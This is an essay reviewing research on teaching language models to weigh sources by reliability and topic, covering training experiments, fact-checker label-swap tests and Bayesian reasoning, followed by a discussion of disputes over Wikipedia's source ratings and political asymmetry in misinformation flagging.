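Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used random strings as stand-ins for sources. The work dates from 2023, and its main model was Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a made-up alias, so that a question might ask what xyz did, with "queen" as the answer. Separate lines of text, called definitions, linked the aliases to the real names, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first string is a tag that plays the part of the source. The training had two stages:

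1. Train the model on definitions and questions together. Definitions with one tag always fit the answers, and definitions with the other tag never do.
2. Train the model on definitions of new aliases, with both tags but no questions.

When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions had the reliable tag, even though the definitions with the other tag were just as accurate. The tags were random, so the difference must have come from the first stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model has learned how much to learn from each source. The effect was small but statistically clear over 20 runs.

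The effect first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. This may be partly because the task requires background knowledge that smaller models may lack, such as that Socrates did not live in Britain. A much smaller model, trained from scratch on a number puzzle that needed no such knowledge, also showed a weak effect.

When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag. This may partly be because the model learned to discount the unreliable source without giving the reliable one extra weight, but that doesn't explain why it did better with the new tag. When the researchers merged the two stages, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. If the first result carried over to real training, a new website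 could influence a model more than an established and accurate one.

The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted accuracy. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it. When the tags were right for 95% of the aliases, the model absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true ones with the bad tag, even though the training questions contradicted the false ones. This could be a problem for topic-specific trust, because a source's weak subject may account for only 5% of what it publishes. The exceptions in the experiment followed no pattern that the model could learn. An easy next step would be to put them all in one subject, such as definitions of scientists.

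Nobody has fully explained the effect. With the reliable tag, the parameter updates from training on definitions were more closely aligned with the updates from training on the matching questions. Learning such a definition may therefore also move the model towards the right answers. For topic-specific trust, this alignment would have to depend on the combination of tag and subject.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, got a similar result with invented newspapers. They trained Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people. Some biographies began with "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some people, extra biographies with no named source supported one newspaper's version more often than the other's, by up to nine to one. The model came to prefer the newspapers with more support, even for people who had no extra biographies. When support was equal,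 it had almost no preference.

This is agreement with the majority, so, like the basic truth-discovery loop, it can reward a newspaper for repeating a popular error.

In another version, every biography cited the same newspaper, and only the volume number (below or above 1,000) showed which group a biography belonged to. The model learned this distinction too, so trust can depend on more than a source's name. But the model needed only the volume number, whereas topic-specific trust requires it to consider source and topic together, because the same topic has to count in favour of one source and against another.

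### Training with web addresses attached

Ordinary training data usually omits where a text came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training. Their method, MeCo, leaves the domain out for the last 10% so that the model also works without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way reached the same average test score after 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) as an ordinary one did after 240 billion.

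*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared full web addresses with other labels on a model of similar size. The table gives average scores from both studies, but the columns aren't comparable with each other because the studies used different data and tests.

| Label in front of each document | Gao and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 56.7 | 47.8 |
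| Address replaced by a random string | 56.7 | Not tested |
| Topic | 56.6 | 46.7 |
| Address and topic | Not tested | 46.7 |

Addresses helped in both studies, but the results for topics differed, possibly because the labels did. Gao and colleagues had a language model write a short topic for each document, such as "technology leader biography", while Fan and colleagues sorted documents into 24 topics and 24 formats. Chance may also explain the different topic results, since the differences are only about one point and Gao and colleagues ran each version once. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the MeCo result itself, although they used different data and tests.

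The last row is the most discouraging for topic-specific trust, because adding a topic label to the address removed the gain. Fan and colleagues suggest that the groups a model forms from addresses may not match the categories they assigned. A full address often already hints at the topic, so the label may have added little except a competing way to sort the documents.

Neither study shows that the models learned whom to trust. The result with random strings shows that a model doesn't need to recognise the names, only to identify which documents belong together. That is consistent with learned trust, since the tags in the alias experiment were random too, but it is equally consistent with other explanations. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or may only organise the training text better without distinguishing good groups from bad ones.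 Their tests include no questions that sources in the training data answer differently, so they can't separate these two possibilities.

Gao and colleagues found that putting a web address in front of a question changes the model's answer. On a test of common sense, the trivia site factmonster.com raised the score from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the forum 4chan lowered it to 53.6%. The model had clearly linked addresses to the quality of answers. But it may have been imitating the kind of text found at each address, which it could do without treating that text as reliable.

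Source-aware training, which Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues published in 2024, instead aims to teach a model to name the document behind an answer. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the method adds an identifier after each document. This could help users check a claim, but it is poorly suited to teaching trust. A language model reads from left to right, so an identifier at the end can't affect how it processes the text before it. In the newspaper experiment, the model's internal states separated the two groups of newspapers when the name came first but not when it came last.

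### Training a model to judge what it reads

Other methods train a model to handle the documents in its prompt. In 2024, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further, on documents marked with their credibility. A model trained this way learns to use the marks, and whoever writes them decides whether they depend on the topic. This is probably the easiest way to get topic-specific behaviour, because the model only has to learn what "low credibility" means, but it still requires a source for the marks.

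Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, train without such marks. They wrote four versions of 1,000 questions, with no hint, a wrong hint, a right hint or an irrelevant one. The hints looked like they came from sources such as search results, lecture notes and answer keys. Wrong hints misled even strong models. GPT-5.5 failed 10.5% of the questions it could answer without a hint, and Claude Opus 4.8 failed 12%.

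Their method, SCOPE, uses a separate set of questions that a model gets right without a hint but wrong after a misleading one. It trains the model to prefer its right response to its wrong one in all four versions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.2 3B.

| Training | No hint | Wrong hint | Right hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 |
| On questions with wrong hints only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 |
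| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 |

The model in the middle row was trained only on wrong hints. It learned to avoid whatever the hint recommended, so right hints lowered its score by more than 14 points. SCOPE protected against wrong hints nearly as well and kept the benefit of right ones.

However, SCOPE doesn't teach trust in particular sources. The right and wrong hints for each question have the same style and type of source, so an answer key is as likely to be wrong as right, and knowing the source doesn't help the model judge the hint. The model can improve only by checking the hint or relying on its own answer. The training also uses questions the model could already solve, but knowing which sources to trust is most useful for questions it can't solve.

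Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, go further into how an answer uses its sources. A reward model is a separate model that scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Theirs asks up to six questions in order and stops at the first failure:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant document?
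2. Do at least two cited sources support it?
3. Do those sources rest on independent evidence?
4. Does the answer notice any conflict between sources?
5. If there is a conflict, does the answer say which source claims what? If there isn't, does it avoid claiming too much or too little?
6. In a conflict, does it weigh authority, date and internal consistency?

The score runs from 1 for failing the first question to 7 for passing all of them. The cited sources were often not independent. The researchers examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant by the Chinese company Tencent, all of which had passed a check for correctness. A third of these answers cited several pages that traced back to the same original evidence.

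The researchers trained a reward model with 4 billion parameters, raising the share of test cases it scored correctly from 38% to 84%. They then used it to train a model that writes answers from fixed search results. An independent judge model's average score for these answers rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share scoring 5 or more rose from 19% to 40%. The score doesn't measure whether an answer is true, so the training may have improved the use of evidence without making the answers more accurate.

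This method could teach topic-specific trust through the authority level that comes with each document, which the sixth question uses. If that level describes a whole website, the reward will teach a global score. Setting a level for each pair of website and topic would make the score topic-specific, with no other change to the method. But an answer reaches the sixth question only if there is a conflict and it has passed the first five, so the training would need many constructed examples of such conflicts.

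### Why a model may learn the source and miss the topic

Statisticians distinguish a main effect, such as one source being more reliable than another on average, from an interaction, which depends on a particular combination of source and topic. A model is likely to learn the main effect first, because it usually improves predictions far more than the interaction does.

Source A from the first section is right on 95% of its sport statements and 60% of its medical statements, and 90% of its statements are about sport. A model predicting whether each of A's statements is correct might start by giving every one a probability of 50%. The table shows how much the model's average squared error falls when it learns A's overall reliability, and how much further the error falls when it learns A's reliability on each topic.

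| Training data | Gain from the overall figure | Extra gain from the topic figures |
|---|---|---|
| Source A as published, 90% sport | 0.172 | 0.011 |
| Source A with equal amounts of sport and medicine | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| A source right on 90% of one topic and 30% of another, in equal amounts | 0.010 | 0.090 |

In the data as published, a source's overall reliability figure helps about 16 times as much as adding its topic figures does. With equal amounts of data on each topic, it helps only 2.5 times as much. In the last row, the topic figures help nine times as much as the overall figure, so a model can't do well without them.

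There is also little data on each pair of source and topic. With 1,000 sources and 20 topics, the main effects can be described with 1,020 numbers, one for each source and one for each topic, but describing every pair takes 20,000. A model may also learn the shortcut of trusting any source whose name matches the topic.

The usual checks can miss the problem too. If a model gives every statement by A a 91.5% probability of being true, it will look perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches how often A is right overall. The error shows up only when someone checks sport and medicine separately.

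### The closest published tests

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models in 670,000 trials. The models changed their answers more for a popular source than for a reliable one, though both effects were small. Current training therefore seems to do little to teach models to favor reliable sources even in general, let alone by topic.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) comes closer to testing how source and topic interact. It gives fictional informants identical track records and compares how much the model relies on those records when an informant attributes an event to a natural cause or to a spiritual one. This measures how far a track record carries over to another kind of claim. But the model reads the record in its prompt instead of learning it in training, and the causes are neither true nor false within the task, so there is no correct level of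 trust to compare the model's with.

### A possible training recipe

Researchers could already test this directly by inventing 20 sources and six topics and writing 50 statements for each source-topic pair. The total of 6,000 statements would be similar in scale to the 4,000 people in the alias experiment.

| Sources | Right on topics 1 to 3 | Right on topics 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90% | 30% |
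| 8 | 30% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |

The first 16 sources force the model to combine source and topic. The last four keep it from learning that every source is unreliable on some topic. As in the crossed test described earlier, neither the names nor the style of the statements should hint at reliability. Each name should come before its statement.

Training could then follow the two stages of the alias experiment. The first stage would include questions that show which statements were true. The second would add new statements by the same sources without any questions. The experiment would then test whether the model absorbs more from each source on the topics where that source is reliable.

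**Held-out pairs.** Good results on new statements from source-topic pairs seen in training show only that the model has learned a table of each pair's reliability. Ahdritz and Kleiman expect it to be hard to teach models to judge sources better without overfitting to the sources in the training set. Researchers should therefore leave some pairs out of training. Suppose a source from the first row never appears with topic 6 in training. It is right 66% of the time on average on the other five topics, so a model that has learned only main effects will predict about 66% on topic 6. A model that has learned that sources weak on topics 4 and 5 are usually weak on topic 6 will predict much closer to 30%.

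This works only because the invented sources follow a pattern. If a source's reliability on each topic were unrelated to everything else, no training could teach a model to predict the missing figure, and the best estimate would be close to the source's average.

**A reward for calibrated confidence.** The next step is to give the model questions on which two sources disagree, and to reward both the answer and the confidence it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this formula:

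*reward = c − (q − c)²*

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and q is the model's stated probability of being right. They prove that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability. On a set of questions that require combining several passages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with this reward and 0.37 with a reward for right answers alone. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On other kinds of question the difference was smaller, with gaps of 0.21 and 0.46.

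The formula rewards a model for learning about topics even when they don't change its answer. When sources A and B disagree about sport, A is right 89% of the time. A model that follows A and states 89% confidence earns 0.79 on average, while one that follows A but states 73%, based on global scores, earns 0.77. A reward for correctness alone would be the same for both models. The difference is much larger on medicine, where following B with the right confidence earns 0.73 and following A with 73% confidence earns −0.32.

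Telling a model how reliable a source is may not be enough. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that two models moved towards a predictor's answer on multiple-choice questions even when the prompt gave the predictor's reliability as 0%, which should have counted against that answer. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers, can also make it rely too much on a label, so the training should include cases where the better source is wrong.

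**A separate judgement of the sources.** The same sources could also appear with their track records in the prompt, as in the crossed test. Zhou and colleagues found that small models trained only on final answers mostly ignored such records. One model did better when it first had to name the reliable source from the records alone and received a separate reward for that. Its accuracy on a coding test rose from 75.7% to 89.2%. When the same reward was added without separating the steps, accuracy fell to 55.4%, because the model relied on clues in the current answers instead of the records. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only 74 questions, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

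That method hides the new question during the first step, so the model can only judge each source in general. To teach topic-specific trust, the first step would have to reveal the topic but not the question, or ask the model to judge each source on every topic. Training should then reward the model for naming the source with the better record on that topic, even if its overall record is worse.

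## Should a source's rating change the answer or only the confidence?

The training recipe in the previous section rewards a model for siding with the source that has the better record on a topic. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, argue instead that the text of the evidence alone should decide an automated fact-checker's verdict. Under their proposed rule, trust labels change only the model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence.

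The paper gives two reasons for letting a source's rating change the model's confidence but not its verdict. First, whoever runs the system attaches the ratings, so a rating can be wrong, out of date or altered by an attacker while the text stays the same. Second, a model that can lower its confidence or ask for another search can signal doubt about a source in those ways, so it loses nothing by leaving the verdict unchanged. The paper presents the rule as a design choice and accepts that others are defensible, such as giving no verdict when every source is poor.

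### The label-swap test

Each test item is a claim with several pieces of evidence, each with a text, a web domain and a trust label. The model classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or not being enough to decide. It also outputs a confidence from 0 to 1 and whether it needs to search further. Su and colleagues then swap the HIGH and LOW trust labels, keep the texts and domains the same, and run the model again. They count a changed verdict only if the model's confidence was at least 0.7 in one of the two runs.

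The experiments used 984 real-world claims with web evidence (the main setting), 400 claims whose sources often conflict, and 200 claims about scientific abstracts. Each set was tested with a neutral prompt and with one that stated the rule, which makes six settings. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters (4B and 8B), each tested before and after reinforcement learning on fact-checking, plus Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model.

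Confidence moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, and so did requests for more searching, but the verdicts also changed. The one exception among the 50 comparisons, for Veri-R1, rested on only ten pairs of answers.

| Model, main setting | Confident verdicts that changed | Confident verdicts that reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3 4B after training | 8.9% | 1.9% |
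| Qwen3 8B | 10.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3 8B after training | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% |

Across all six settings, the swap changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts for the Qwen3 models and up to 50% for Veri-R1. Most changes were to or from "not enough information". One claim was that the US immigration agency ICE had removed thousands of gang members. The evidence was two figures from ice.gov, 5,396 and 5,872. With HIGH labels, the trained 4B model answered "supports" with 95% confidence. With LOW labels, it answered "not enough information" with 30% to 50% confidence and asked for another search. Under the proposed rule, the model's only mistake was changing its verdict.

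Reversals between "supports" and "refutes" are harder to justify. For the trained 4B model, 74% of these reversals occurred on items where the swap only lowered labels. Su and colleagues argue that no weighting of sources by reliability could explain these cases. That seems too strong, because such items can also include MEDIUM or UNKNOWN sources. Those sources keep their labels in the swap, so they could outweigh a source that drops from HIGH to LOW. The argument is stronger for items whose sources all started as HIGH.

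Stating the rule in the prompt made things worse in 14 of 15 comparisons. For the trained 4B model, the share of changed verdicts rose from 8.9% to 20.0%. But the prompt also advised the model to ask for more searching instead of committing to a verdict when only LOW sources were available. Almost all the changes were to or from "not enough information", so the model may have been following that advice.

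### Training on both versions of the labels

At 8B, reinforcement learning increased verdict changes in all six settings, although the reward covered only the answer's format, verdict and citations. The training data may explain the increase. Among the 311 training claims, every claim with a LOW source had "refutes" as its correct verdict, and every supported claim had only HIGH sources. A model could therefore earn reward by answering "refutes" whenever it saw a LOW label, without reading the text. That shortcut would fail whenever a LOW source reported something true. The correlation also makes it hard to tell whether the increase came from reinforcement learning itself or from this particular training set.

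The results don't fit the shortcut very well, though. A model that had learned to read LOW as "refutes" should reverse its verdict more often, but at 8B reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6% in the main setting, while changes to or from "not enough information" rose from 6.3% to 12.5%. The trained model also gave that verdict 26% of the time, up from 16%, so more of its verdicts may have been close enough to the decision boundary for a label to change them.

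The proposed remedy is to train on every labelled claim twice, once with the original labels and once with HIGH and LOW swapped, keeping the correct verdict the same. LOW labels then appear with true claims as well as false ones. The reward does not penalize the model for changing its confidence or its search decision.

In the 4B model, the remedy lowered the share of changed verdicts in four of the six settings, by a relative 7% to 35%. In the main setting, the share fell from 8.9% to 7.8% with no loss of accuracy. The benefit carried over to a test with all the labels removed, a condition not included in training. But reversals stayed at 1.9%. Of 29 claims whose verdicts had changed in at least four of five ordinary training runs, 23 still changed in all three runs with the remedy.

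The remedy had no detectable effect at 8B (15.0% without it and 14.7% with it). Su and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that training may have been too weak because they had to use a learning rate four times smaller for the same 25 steps.

The remedy also has a drawback if the labels are accurate. It teaches the model that a label is unrelated to whether a claim is true, even though a good reliability rating is supposed to help predict this.

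### Bare statements and checkable evidence

Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, distinguishes verification, where a reader can inspect the proof or data, from testimony, where the reader has to rely on the source. Ignoring the source is right for verification but discards evidence when the reader has only testimony.

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely answers to whether a drug is approved for children, and a website then says it is, without giving evidence. By the odds formula, if the site is right 90% of the time on such questions, the probability of "yes" is 90%. If the site is right only 30% of the time, the probability is 30%, so "no" is the better answer. A fact-checker that kept "yes" and only lowered its confidence to 30% would be giving an answer it rated as probably wrong, so the answer to a yes/no question should change once confidence in it falls below 50%.

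Suppose the site reports that a city's population fell by more than 10%, gives two census figures and links to the official table. The model opens the table, confirms the figures and calculates the percentage drop. If this kind of check is right 98% of the time, independently of the site, a successful check multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.98/0.02, or 49.

| Evidence for "yes" | Site right 90% of the time | Site right 30% of the time |
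|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 90% | 30% |
| Statement and successful check | 99.8% | 95.5% |

The rating changes the answer in the first row but only the confidence in the second. The rule that Su and colleagues propose therefore matches the odds formula when the text can be checked well. Any check that is right more than 70% of the time outweighs the low rating of a site that is wrong 70% of the time.

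A text can contain data that its reader can't check. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) asked 97 sixth-form students to rate how convincing they found the argument that a drug was safe because one experiment, or fifty, had found no side effects. The report came from either the journal *Science* or a circular email, and other versions covered different subjects. The students found arguments more convincing when the evidence was greater or the source better, and especially convincing when both were true.

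This matches the Bayesian model that Hahn and colleagues propose, in which a source's reliability limits how much its evidence can count. If a circular email describes fifty experiments, they count only as far as the email can be trusted that they took place. For example, if a source is accurate with probability 60% and otherwise answers yes or no at random, its report can't raise a probability of 50% above 80%, even if the evidence it reports is perfect.

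A rule that bases the answer on a page's text has a serious problem, because people who publish false pages control the text but usually not the labels. The false article about trading fines in Shah and Ozgur's experiment, for example, cited a study that did not exist. Ignoring labels protects against false labels, which are probably a less common attack than false text.

The ICE figures are also testimony, since nobody can verify a count of removals from the number alone. If ice.gov really were unreliable, "not enough information" would be the right verdict. In more than half of its verdict changes, the trained 4B model likewise withdrew a verdict after the swap lowered the reliability labels. Those labels were false, but the model could have known that only from the domain names or its own knowledge.

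Models sometimes let the source affect judgements that should depend on the text. In a study that Loi describes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument about AI policy at 0.64 when it came from College Republicans and 0.36 when the same words came from the anti-war group CODEPINK. For a civil-rights argument, the ratings were almost the same (0.72 and 0.74). Doubt about whether CODEPINK would make the national-security argument seems to have lowered the score for its reasoning. Loi recommends judging the source and the argument separately, which would also make it easier to see when a source's rating has changed the answer.

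What a source says can also be evidence of how reliable it is. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* gives the example of someone who says the Earth is flat and is therefore less likely to be reliable. Similarly, a model that finds an arithmetic error on a page should trust the page's unsupported statements less, particularly those on the same topic.

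*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* reports a survey of 299 US users, most of whom agreed that a model should change its answer more for a more reliable source. The survey measured users' expectations, so it doesn't show whether answers are more accurate when a source's rating changes the answer or only the confidence.

The swap test suggests that labels may be changing verdicts on the wrong claims. The untrained Qwen3 models changed 8% to 11% of confident verdicts in the main setting, but only 5% to 6% on the claims whose sources often conflict, where reliability should matter most. Researchers could investigate this by sorting the claims by whether the model can check the evidence. On the Bayesian view, swapping accurate labels should often change the verdict when conflicting sources give only bare statements, and rarely when the text settles the question.

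### Labels for each source and topic

Topic-conditional labels strengthen the case for letting a rating change the answer, because an accurate rating for the question's topic is more informative than an overall one. If sources A and B from the first section gave opposite answers to a medical question and neither offered evidence, B's higher medical score would be a reason to prefer its answer, but a system that can't use ratings in its verdict would have no basis for choosing between them.

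A topic label could help in cases like the ICE example, because Su and colleagues' labelling rules rate government websites as HIGH even when an agency is reporting on its own success.

The benefit depends on accurate ratings. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a system that stores facts and uses reliability ratings to resolve contradictions. When the ratings varied and matched the sources' true reliability, the system scored 100, compared with 74.3 for always keeping the latest statement. When every statement had the same rating, the system scored 67.1, compared with 73.5 for keeping the latest.

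Topic labels also rest on fewer checked statements, but this matters less for the verdict than one might expect. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes a model by Olsson in which a single report changes a belief only through the average of the reliabilities the source might have. Suppose one website has a long record on medical topics and is right 60% of the time. Another is new, and is equally likely to be right 90% or 30% of the time. Both averages are 60%, so a medical statement without supporting evidence deserves the same probability from either site.

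Further checking is more useful for the new site than for the established one. If more checks showed which kind of source the new site was, a reader could believe it if it were the first kind and believe the opposite if it were the second, and would be right 80% of the time on average. More checks on the established site would leave the reader at 60%. So the rating should affect the verdict, while the amount of data behind it should affect the decision to search, which is a good reason to keep the search decision as a separate output, as Su and colleagues do.

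A short record is especially risky to rely on when it suggests that a source is usually wrong. Suppose a source got 2 of 5 medical statements right, and every level of reliability was equally likely beforehand. There is still a 34% chance that it is right more than half the time. With 40 right out of 100, the chance is about 2%. Merdes and colleagues note that if few sources systematically mislead, assuming that none do may make beliefs more accurate, because it avoids mistaking honest sources for liars. A cautious system could therefore give no weight to a source with a short, poor record, and treat its statements as evidence for the opposite only after many more checks.

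A source that is usually wrong can still be useful when there are more than two possible answers. For example, one that is right 40% of the time on four-choice questions does better than guessing. Language models handle very unreliable sources badly. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, some models followed a source with 0% reliability, even though the same models moved away from an answer when the prompt said outright that it was wrong. It may be safer to calculate the effect of a source's rating outside the model.

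Models also have trouble judging how much evidence is behind a figure. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine models a coin's record and then showed them new tosses. A summary of 64 tosses should count for eight times as much as a summary of 8, but models with 8 to 12 billion parameters gave both the weight of a few dozen tosses. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, they gave the 64-toss summary the weight of 58 to 67 tosses. A label such as "right on 4 of 5 medical statements" may therefore work better if the model has to restate the numbers before using them, although nobody seems to have tested this with sources.

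*BaRe-Mem* (2026) has a program do this calculation. The program scores an answer by adding two terms, one for the source's record on similar questions and one for evidence in the answer itself, and updates both as it verifies more answers. Adding them makes sense when the model can check the content independently. When the model has only the source's report of the evidence, as with the fifty experiments in the email, the source's record should instead limit how much the content counts.

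## What are the risks of building editorial consensus into a model?

If a rating can change a model's answer, whoever writes the ratings influences what the model tells people. The perennial sources list is an attractive place to get them because it is free, public and already rates some sources separately by topic. It is also the subject of a long political dispute, and a developer who copies the ratings into a model takes a position in that dispute, intentionally or not.

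### The case for community ratings

A developer who doesn't use a community's list has to write ratings in private, buy them from a company, or rely on whatever opinions the model picked up in training. Wikipedia's ratings are easier to inspect than any of these. Anyone can read the debate behind a rating, look up the articles that persuaded the editors, and ask them to reconsider. NewsGuard, by comparison, allows researchers to publish only five of its ratings as examples. Wikipedia's volunteers also don't sell their ratings. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, said after the decision on the ADL that it does not intervene in how editors classify sources.

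Other raters also tend to agree with each other, which suggests that source ratings reflect something real. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings that together covered 11,520 websites. The raters used different criteria, from transparency to factual accuracy, but the correlation between any two sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Wikipedia's list was not one of the six, so the study supports that list only indirectly. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that averaging the scores would not remove a bias that all the raters share.

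The raters agreed more on which sites were better than on how good they were. NewsGuard treats a score below 60 out of 100 as failing basic standards. On a common scale, 80% of the sites rated by one group of fact-checkers scored below 60, compared with 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates news outlets. Much of the gap is probably because the fact-checkers had rated mostly poor sites, but it still means that a developer can't apply one list's cut-off to another.

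### Reactions to three decisions

In February 2017 English Wikipedia's editors banned most uses of the Daily Mail, making it the first source they deprecated. The newspaper strongly contested the decision. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, defended it, saying the Mail ran untrue stories. An editorial in *The Times* suggested that the editors were motivated less by accuracy than by dislike of the Mail's opinions. Some editors who opposed the ban argued that the newspaper was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. They were in effect asking for separate ratings by topic and period, which the Mail did not get. Editors confirmed the ban in 2018.

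The debates about Fox News involved more than 100 editors and ran to hundreds of thousands of words. Many editors tried to separate bias from reliability. Some argued that even a reliable outlet will make a steady number of errors and retractions. This is a strong objection to judging a source by its known mistakes, because a list of mistakes doesn't show how many stories the outlet published. Twenty false stories are 2% of an outlet's output if it publishes 1,000 stories and 0.02% if it publishes 100,000. A famous outlet also has more critics looking for its mistakes.

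More than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the 2024 decision on the ADL, and the ADL called it part of a campaign to delegitimise the organisation. Dov Waxman, a professor of Israel studies, said that American Jews would have a real problem if journalists began to ignore the ADL's data on antisemitism. The editors argued in part that the ADL had started to count some pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents. This is mainly a disagreement about how to define antisemitism. A fact-checker could confirm that every protest took place and still not settle whether the ADL's total was right. A rating based partly on such a disagreement reflects one side's definition, and a model given only the rating has no way to detect this.

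### Who decides, and who is left to decide

Critics also object to the people who make the decisions. Editors are mostly anonymous volunteers, and nobody vets their expertise. In 2024 the journalist Ashley Rindsberg called the list the creation of a single influential editor, and in 2025 the Media Research Center, a conservative US group, described it as a blacklist of conservative outlets. Editors have also deprecated sources on the left, including Occupy Democrats, The Grayzone and MintPress News, and they rate Daily Kos as generally unreliable. These examples don't show that editors hold both sides to the same standard.

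In 2023, the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argued that Wikipedia's editors took sides on contested subjects by classifying sources. In his account, the encyclopedia came to oppose pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, and people came to see it as somewhat liberal on US politics. Editors on the losing side became discontented, and many left. Steinsson regards the result as a success, but the losing side included editors more supportive of conservatism as well as supporters of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. When any of these editors leave, the next debate has fewer dissenters, so a clear consensus among those who remain is weaker evidence than it looks.

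Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, made the best-known proposals for change. He published his "Nine Theses" on the site on 29 September 2025, according to The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers. The theses include ending decisions by consensus, allowing competing articles on the same subject, and abolishing source blacklists, according to Edit History's *Larry Sanger’s Nine Theses on Wikipedia, Ranked*. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, describes his argument that partisan bias explains why editors accept CNN and the Washington Post but avoid The Federalist and The Epoch Times. He also wants the people with the most power over Wikipedia to give their real names.

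In June 2026 editors indefinitely banned Sanger from editing after concluding that he had called on followers outside Wikipedia to influence its content, as Slashdot's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'* reports. Sanger replied that a "mob" had blocked him for trying to bring in a more intellectually diverse group. The ban shows that people try to recruit supporters for these debates, though not whether the source ratings are accurate. A list that fed several popular chatbots would be a more valuable target.

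The proposal to name editors would make it easier to check them for conflicts of interest, but also easier for a government to pressure editors whose ratings it disliked. In 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives demanded information about Wikipedia editors over coverage of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, according to Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually*. Techdirt opposes the proposal, arguing that it would undermine intellectual freedom.

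### Do unequal ratings prove bias?

Suppose 10 of 100 left-leaning websites and 30 of 100 right-leaning websites regularly publish false stories. A rater who never makes a mistake will give low ratings to three times as many right-leaning sites as left-leaning ones. A biased rater could produce the same totals if 20 sites in each group were unreliable, so the totals alone can't show whether the rater is biased.

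Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) make this argument about social media companies in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. People who used pro-Trump hashtags shared four times as many links to low-quality outlets as people who used pro-Biden ones. Because this comparison depends on who rates the outlets, the researchers used ratings from eight professional fact-checkers and from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. The difference appeared with both sets of ratings, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Social media users actions rather than biased policies could drive differences*.

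*Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* found a similar pattern using ratings compiled independently of NewsGuard. The share of Republican politicians' links that went to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while for Democrats it stayed below 1%. The second set of ratings is useful evidence that the pattern isn't due to one company's mistakes, but weaker evidence against a bias that professional news raters might share.

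Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes instead of outlet ratings. In Community Notes, users of X write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users vote on whether each note is helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The study covered 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024.

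| | Posts by Democrats | Posts by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 40% | 60% |
| Proposed notes rated helpful | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Share of helpful notes | 30% | 70% |

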